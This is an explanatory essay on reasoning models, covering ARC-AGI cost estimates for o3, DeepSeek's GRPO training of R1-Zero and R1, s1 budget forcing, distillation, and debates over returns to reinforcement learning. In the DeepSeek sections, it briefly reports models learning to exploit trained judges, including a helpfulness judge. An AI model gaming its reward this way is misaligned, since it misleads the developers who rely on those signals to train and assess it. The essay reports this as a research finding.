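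The other headline result came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5%. o1 did better, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* still called its scores modest beside its exam results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results at two budgets on 100 puzzles that were not public:

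| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |

The larger budget used about 172 times as much compute and added 11.8 points, or roughly five points per tenfold increase in compute. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would have cost about $5.

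Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought much as AlphaZero searches through moves, with a second model judging them. He thought such a search explained why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, but the number of attempts is a simpler explanation. Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens at both budgets, and 1,024 of them add up to 57 million. The extra compute therefore went into more attempts rather than longer ones, so the difference between the two scores measures the effect of parallel scaling and can't be used to judge the effect of longer reasoning.

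The cost per puzzle is an estimate, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize multiplied the tokens by the price of a comparable model, and twice changed which model it used. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) recorded the original figure for the smaller budget, $6,677 for a set of 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. In April, Ord (2025) pointed out that the estimate for the non-public puzzles had risen from $20 to $200. Applying each price to the tokens in the table above gives:

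| Price taken from | Per million tokens | Smaller budget, per puzzle | Larger budget, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The test never changed, so the token counts are a better guide to how much computing o3 did than the dollar figures are. The scores are also harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained the tested model on three-quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and because the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

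### The dispute over straight lines

In January 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord responded to these results in a Forethought essay on charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis. Simply trying again and again can also produce a straight line on such a chart, so Ord thought OpenAI's charts were little evidence of whether o1 did better than brute force. He guessed that it did, because otherwise o1 would not have taken so long to develop.

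Ord's main complaint about o3 was that nobody had tested it and o1 at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used more than ten times the compute of the cheapest o1 run, and the expensive one more than 1,000 times. He thought the rise from 32% to 88% was better seen as an early look at what would later be affordable, though people were treating it as three months of progress. At the first price estimate, o3 cost about 1,000 times as much as a person. If costs fell fourfold a year, closing that gap would take five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024. Allowing for uncertainty, he guessed that AI would beat o3's best score at human cost in less than six years.

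Ord thought the move from o1-preview to o1 had cut the compute needed for a given score to about a third, which shifts the whole line on these charts to the left. He did not consider this a great advance, because the compute needed still rises exponentially as scores improve. A higher ceiling or a steeper line would impress him more. Chess programs got a steeper line from alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets a program skip moves that can't affect its choice. At best, this halves the exponent in the number of steps, so a search that took a million steps takes a thousand.

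One reply is that training has the same problem. Ten times the compute lowers a model's loss only slightly, yet developers built an industry on such gains. On this view, progress depends on how far the line shifts from one model to the next, since nobody expects to move far along a single model's line. These shifts multiply, so if three successive models each cut the cost of a given score to a tenth, that score becomes 1,000 times cheaper.

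The comparison with training is only partly fair, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer thinking with every answer. This limits how much thinking is worth paying for on ordinary questions, though a few questions may justify a high price. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, points out that a $100,000 query could be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

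Ord was right that the o3 results could not show how fast AI was improving, but the line then shifted much faster than fourfold a year. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI at about $12 per puzzle, nearly 400 times less than the latest estimate for o3 at its larger budget.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The effect of reinforcement learning is clearest in the simpler one, R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and code but not yet taught to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Earlier methods usually began by training the model on worked examples written by people. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

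The prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, then gave the problem. A program marked each response with two rewards of equal weight:

1. An accuracy reward, for a correct answer. In mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known solution. In programming, it ran the code against tests.
2. A format reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

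Researchers now call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek did not grade the quality of the reasoning. It avoided using a trained model as the judge because, in long training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Without such a judge, DeepSeek had to leave out problems that were too hard to check automatically, such as mathematical proofs.

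### A worked example of GRPO

The rewards show which responses were good, but training also needs a rule for changing the parameters. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the others. If the attempts receive rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

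Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. If we ignore the format reward, each right attempt earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token of the two right attempts more probable and every token of the six wrong ones less probable.

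The sizes depend on how many attempts succeed:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

In the first and last rows, all the rewards are equal, so a model learns nothing about accuracy from problems it always solves or never solves. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias, giving extra weight to problems where nearly all the attempts have the same result.

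GRPO also limits how far the model can change at once. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. For each token, training tries to maximize

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D.

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token in a good attempt has become 1 + ε times as probable, raising its probability further during that update brings no benefit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set β very low, at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way over the run.

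Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the key step. The method works because useful habits appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, and DeepSeek could average over about 5.3 million attempts. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions.

The standard alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Long reasoning makes that prediction harder, since the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. So GRPO took less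 computation and was easier to use, but it probably wasn't essential to R1's success. It has remained in use, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes it with the same rewards of one and zero.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training (the first version of the paper gave a final figure of 71.0%). Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. On MATH, the model soon solved nearly all the easier problems, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

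Its responses also grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. Unlike the scheme Nye and colleagues proposed in 2021, DeepSeek's did not penalize using more tokens. If attempts that included checking were more often correct, GRPO would reinforce both the checking and the extra length that came with it.

DeepSeek's choices also made longer responses possible. PPO usually applies its penalty for drifting from the reference model at every token, which can discourage long responses. DeepSeek used GRPO in a way that does not apply the penalty at every token. DeepSeek also raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

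As the responses lengthened, the model began to recheck its work. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reconsidering, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. Part of that increase reflects longer responses. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000, around the time of the new length limit.

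The base model may have picked up some of this behaviour from its training text. DeepSeek found that the web pages it had collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models and a lot of worked mathematics. To test whether reasoning copied from o1 could explain the result, DeepSeek applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce gains without any examples from o1, though the gains were far smaller in this small model.

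The size of the base model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek first tried models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their responses got longer and did not improve meaningfully on AIME. Models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. One possible reason is that, under GRPO, a model that almost never solves a problem has almost no correct attempts to learn from. This supports the view that the method could work only once base models were good enough.

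### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it was poor at following instructions. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It trained the base model on a few thousand long chains of thought, which R1-Zero had written and people and another model had tidied up.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with a further reward for keeping to one language.
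3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which also used trained judges of helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the helpfulness judge only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit it.

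The o1 in this comparison is the version from December 2024:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3, no long reasoning | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |

On AIME 2025, which was held after R1 was trained, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%, so R1's results were not mainly due to having seen the problems before. Training R1-Zero took a little over eight days on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek put the cost of R1-Zero, R1 and their training data at $294,000, excluding the base model and earlier experiments with smaller models.

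R1's release also provided some of the numbers that OpenAI had left off its charts. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a vote among sixteen GPT-4o attempts barely raised its score, even though together they used more tokens than one R1 attempt. Repeating short answers clearly didn't match R1's performance, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of longer output from that of better training.

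### Distillation

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to train smaller open models from other companies. This is called distillation: the small model learns to imitate a large one's responses, with no reinforcement learning of its own. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, distilled | 28.9% |
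| Qwen, 7 billion, distilled | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, distilled | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, with its own reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% |

The models in the last two rows started from the same base model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, one still scored 26 points lower than the other, which had been trained to imitate R1. Expensive training of one large model could therefore give many small ones most of its skill at mathematics. But the smallest model didn't gain R1's wider knowledge. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o.

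### What did not work for DeepSeek

DeepSeek had also tried the two approaches that most researchers favoured in mid-2024, and reported why it gave them up. One was to reward each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Labels from models were unreliable, and labels from people were too expensive at scale. The model could also exploit a trained judge of steps, and retraining the judge complicated the process. DeepSeek still thought that step-level judges were good at choosing among finished answers.

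The other approach was Monte Carlo tree search, as in AlphaGo. The model divided its answers into parts, and a value model, which estimates how promising a partial answer is, guided the search through them. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited the number at each point, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre answers. The search also depended on the value model, which was hard to train well. AlphaGo had improved by repeatedly training on the results of its own search, and DeepSeek could not reproduce that cycle with text. These failures come from one company, which says they don't prove the methods can't work. But both difficulties follow from differences between games and language that were already clear in 2021.

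### s1: a thousand examples and the word "Wait"

In *s1*, published at the end of January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues looked for the simplest way to get a model that improves with longer thinking. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, another early reasoning model, write out its reasoning for each. They chose 1,000 that were well formatted, hard and varied in subject. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model, on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

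Only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the model presumably learned a way of working more than facts or methods. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Simpler ways of choosing 1,000, such as at random, gave AIME scores around 30 points lower on average, while training on all 59,000 brought little further gain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which looks back on s1, concludes that the original model already had a latent ability to reason.

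Muennighoff and colleagues controlled the length of a model's reasoning with a method they called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and adds "Wait" instead. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish. After the added "Wait", it rereads the word and finds three.

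On AIME 2024, forcing the model to continue thinking raised its score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The score levelled off after the software had stopped the model from ending its thinking six times, and doing so too often sent the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the upward slope in s1's charts came mainly from cutting the reasoning short, which lowers the scores at the left-hand end. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, as the score rose after the fourth and fell after the fifth. Muennighoff and colleagues had found a good way to control the length of thinking and a cheap way to start it, but prompting the model to continue was not enough to make much longer thinking useful.

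### What people had not expected

Few outsiders had expected the recipe to be so simple. By February 2024 all its parts were public: problems with checkable answers, training on a model's own successes, and GRPO. STaR, a 2022 method, had trained a model on its own correct solutions. R1-Zero differed mainly in that it started from a much stronger model, also learned from its wrong attempts, and could generate tens of thousands of tokens per attempt.

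Other developers also caught up faster than OpenAI's secrecy might have suggested. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, which scored 50% on AIME 2024, and R1 came out 130 days after o1. The main thing they needed to learn from OpenAI was that the approach worked. R1's parameters were free to download, so anyone with enough chips could soon use a capability that Villalobos and Atkinson had expected to stay largely inside the laboratories.

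It was also surprising that people could read the reasoning. Rewarding correct answers does not train a model to keep writing good English. In 2017, researchers at Facebook used reinforcement learning to train programs to negotiate with each other, and the programs drifted into repetitive strings of words that no person would use. R1-Zero drifted too, but only as far as mixing two languages. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered scores on programming. The chatty, first-person style of R1's reasoning came largely from examples that DeepSeek had edited, and DeepSeek warned that this style could lead users to trust the model too much.

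OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its service for developers and is phasing out o1. Separate reasoning models have largely given way to general models that can either answer at once or think first, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and LG's EXAONE-4.0, which Hariri and colleagues describe as combining a chat mode and a reasoning mode in one model family.

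## Better training or longer output: the dispute over where the gains came from, 2025 to 2026

A reasoning model has had more training than the model it started as, and it writes far more before it answers. The developer pays for the extra training once, but the longer output costs money every time someone uses the model. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training a model and another $100 million a year on running it. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the training bill, it costs $1 million. If answers also become 30 times as long and cost 30 times as much, running the model costs an extra $2.9 billion a year. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but the 1% and the factor of 30 are Toby Ord's rough figures for the first reasoning models.

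If most of the improvement came from training, AI could keep improving without becoming much more expensive to use. If most of it came from longer output, each further gain would multiply the cost of every answer, and progress could stall once users were no longer willing to pay.

### A gain of about ten times

Almost a year after o1 came out, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning, meaning how much more training compute an ordinary model would have needed to do as well. The method had three steps:

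1. Take ordinary models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve of test score against training compute.
2. Find the point on the curve where an ordinary model would match the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide the training compute at that point by the compute that went into the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

The estimated gain was about nine for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other OpenAI models and two mathematics tests were also around ten. Those for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from one to 100, again centred on about ten.

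The pairs are partly guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and that o3 started from GPT-4o, though it may have started from the later GPT-4.1. Epoch AI could not check the result against most other model families, because Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models to fit a curve and it lacked compute estimates for Google's Gemini. The curve is also biased, because later models in a family benefit from better training methods as well as more compute. This makes compute look more effective than it is and the gain from reasoning look smaller.

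The gain varied widely between tests. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. The weak cases included guessing a photograph's location and writing fiction. Reasoning models do best on questions with checkable answers, and benchmarks mostly consist of such questions, so the average gain on ordinary work is probably smaller.

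To separate the effects of training and longer output, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains with extended thinking switched on and off. On a logarithmic scale, the gain with it off was about half the gain with it on. A tenfold gain would thus combine a factor of about 3.2 from training with another 3.2 from longer thinking. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer output.

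### Counting the longer answers

In October 2025 Ord used the same data to separate the gain from training from the gain from longer output. He plotted Claude 3.7's scores at different thinking budgets against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a line through the results. He used the line to estimate what Claude 3.7 would have scored if it had written only as much as Claude 3.5. The difference between that score and Claude 3.5's actual score is the gain from training at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement came from longer output.

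| Test | Gain from training at the old length | Further gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5's. The straight line can't be exactly right near 0% or 100%, and Ord acknowledged that this exaggerated the split on the mock AIME. When he used S-shaped curves instead, length still accounted for the larger share. All three rows come from a single pair of models, and the pairing is Epoch AI's guess. But if Claude 3.7 also had a better starting model, the true gain from reasoning training would be even smaller than the table shows.

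The percentages also depend on which change is counted first. Ord counted the training first and the length second. If he had started with length, Claude 3.5 might have gained almost nothing from writing 30 times as much, since older models that wrote at length tended to repeat themselves or drift off the problem. He would then have attributed nearly all of the 34-point gain on MATH to training. Neither order is more correct, because the gain needs both changes. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long chains of thought.

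His split is more useful for describing costs. Only six of the 34 points are available at the old price per answer. The other 28 require paying for longer output on every question, regardless of how the model learned to use it.

### New abilities or better odds

Another dispute concerned what the training had changed in the model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the same models before that training, giving both many attempts at each problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the attempts. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set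 of quantitative problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts.

Two imaginary problems show how a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average coverage, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

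Training makes the approach that solves A much more common and drives out the rare approach that solves B. Something like this happened in one of Yue and colleagues' runs, where accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage with 256 attempts fell.

The researchers checked whether base models, which had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, were reaching right answers by guessing. One base model had answered 25 very hard GSM8K problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. The base model also assigned a high probability to the solutions that the trained models produced, though that test used only two competition problems. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved a larger share of problems than its starting model at every number of attempts, so imitating a stronger model had added abilities that reinforcement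 learning had not.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce, but gave them no new ones. Even if that is right, the added reliability is very valuable. Repeated sampling often produces right answers that nobody can pick out, whereas reinforcement learning makes the right answer likely on the first attempt. The conclusion matters more for future progress, because a method that only brings out existing abilities must eventually run out of them.

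In later experiments, the result depended on the problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and gave it up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On mathematics tests, they usually saw the same loss of coverage as Yue and colleagues. On BoxNet, a planning task the model had rarely solved, single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the change in coverage on a programming test.

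Cheng and colleagues also collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from the model before and after training, and sorted them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the earlier 16. On one programming question, all 16 earlier solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used a faster binary search. This doesn't prove that training created the strategy, because the untrained model might have used binary search in its next hundred attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing the odds of existing strategies can raise or lower coverage.

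Chess allows a closer look because a program can check every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games, then on written lines of play, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started below 5% probability, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. This mixture explains why accuracy on the first attempt kept rising while, for the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed.

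By late 2026 the evidence favoured a middle position. Reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses what it can already do, but when its success rate on a problem rises from one in a thousand to one in three, that is a new ability for anyone who can make only a few attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested rival explanations on hard competition problems, and its subtitle describes reinforcement learning's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

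### The falling return on reinforcement learning

In a second analysis that month, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argued that adding more reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive. He estimated that the unnumbered horizontal axes on OpenAI's two charts for o1 each cover about a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. That is about 30 points per tenfold increase in inference and 16 per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, so a hundredfold increase in inference would achieve as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 showed a similar slope for reinforcement learning, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

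Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which had needed about 100 times as much training compute. He took that step to be worth about 1,000 times as much inference, and therefore a million times as much reinforcement learning. The result depends heavily on the exchange rate between training and inference. Jones measured a rate in Hex at which 100 times the training is worth only about 225 times the search, which would reduce the million to about 50,000. Either increase is far beyond what a developer could afford soon.

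Reinforcement learning had looked cheap because it started so small:

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Rise in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

An xAI chart, also without numbers, suggested that Grok 4 had reached the last row in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5. He thought most further gains from this kind of scaling would then have to come from longer output.

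Ord also offered a reason for the poor return. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. Picking one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Most tokens are fairly predictable, so by the end of pretraining each provides perhaps three bits. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, a whole attempt provides at most one bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and to 0.08 at 1%. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens before anyone checks its work, the ratio is about three million.

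This argument doesn't fully explain the slope. If reinforcement learning were always 30,000 times less efficient, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift sideways but stay just as steep. The curve flattens only if efficiency falls as training goes on, which longer attempts could cause. In R1-Zero's training, response length grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Total computation then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, though a developer could avoid some of this effect by limiting response length.

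A bit recording whether a proof worked is also more useful to a model than a bit of a forum comment's exact wording. In the s1 experiment, a thousand worked examples were enough to start an ordinary model reasoning at length, so that change can't have required much information. The argument is more convincing about how broadly a model improves. Ord expected improvements to spread less to other tasks than they had in the GPT-3 and GPT-4 years, because reinforcement learning teaches a model about the tasks its developer chose, whereas pretraining teaches it something about every subject in its text.

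### Curves for reinforcement learning

Neither of OpenAI's charts shows where the gains stop. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large public study of this, using more than 400,000 hours of time on Nvidia GB200 chips. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of the training. They fitted the results with a curve that levels off:

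pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. With an invented start of 30% and a ceiling of 60%, the formula gives:

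| Computation | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of C_mid | 32.7% | 30.3% |
| C_mid | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 × C_mid | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| 10 × C_mid | 57.3% | 59.7% |
| 100 × C_mid | 59.7% | 60.0% |

The last tenfold increase adds 2.4 points in one column and 0.3 in the other. A developer who saw only the steep middle of the curve would expect much larger gains.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000. The model followed the predicted curve closely. For a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other.

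The ceiling depended on the method. Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, although the change mattered much less when combined with the other improvements. Several popular techniques made training faster without raising the ceiling much. Some methods that led at small budgets would have lost at large ones, so comparing only current scores in a short trial can lead to the wrong choice.

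In the same study, letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed training at first but raised the ceiling on performance. Longer output therefore improved what reinforcement learning could achieve, which is another reason the gains from training and length are hard to separate. The larger model also overtook the smaller one's best result with a sixth as much reinforcement learning, so a better starting model can greatly reduce the amount needed.

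Shen and colleagues measured that second effect in chess, with models from 5 million to a billion parameters. They found that, over the range they tested, a simple formula predicted the score after reinforcement learning:

score = level set by pretraining loss + slope × log₁₀(C / reference amount)

Here C is again the computation spent on reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss reached a higher level, and models that had seen more pretraining text also had a steeper slope. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Because the slope varies with pretraining, the slope measured on o1 and Ord's 10,000-fold figure may not hold for a model with better pretraining.

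In the chess experiments, the best share of computation to devote to reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's developers used only 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. By that standard, the first reasoning models had plenty of room for more reinforcement learning, but this is a large extrapolation because the chess runs used millions of times less computation than Grok 4.

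Predictions still extend only a short way beyond the data. Khatri and colleagues extended their curves by a factor of two or three, on problems like those in the training set. In October 2026 Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a levelling-off curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the computation. Both formulas fitted the early data almost perfectly, so the early results could not show which would be right. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming levelled off. Predictions held up well for mathematics tests but were much less reliable for programming and planning.

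### How long an answer stays expensive

Ord's concern about cost assumes that an answer that needs a lot of thinking today will still need it later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning improves results largely through longer output, but disputed this assumption. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price fell only by a factor of about three, or about five a year. Epoch AI's very rough estimate for the general trend was a five- to tenfold drop per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it costs $500 two years later.

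Part of the fall comes from distillation, which uses an expensive model's reasoning to train a cheaper one. This replaces a cost per answer with a small one-off cost. If each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had 10,000 tokens, and DeepSeek had discarded nine examples for every one it kept, it would have generated 80 billion tokens. A service that writes a billion 500-token answers a day produces that many in under four hours.

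The process has limits. It needs some way to recognise which reasoning succeeded, and Epoch AI notes that distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, and that a model can probably become too small for demanding work. Falling prices are a good answer to the claim that any particular ability will stay expensive. But if each new model needs ten times as much thinking to do something new, the newest abilities will always be expensive.

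Epoch AI also thought the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was thin. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, each tenfold increase in computation improved performance more than twice as much with the best method as with DeepSeek's GRPO. The comparison used much less computation than o1 or o3, but it shows that a better method can change the slope that Ord took as given.

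### Larger tasks or a larger share of the human cost

Rising bills can also have a harmless explanation. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research separates two reasons why using a model may cost more per task. The tasks may be bigger, in which case they would also cost more if a person did them. Or the model's cost may have risen relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper.

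Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. An old model can do one-hour tasks for $5 each, and two possible successors can do eight-hour tasks:

| | Task length | Human cost | Model's cost | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| Successor A | 8 hours | $800 | $40 | 5% |
| Successor B | 8 hours | $800 | $400 | 50% |

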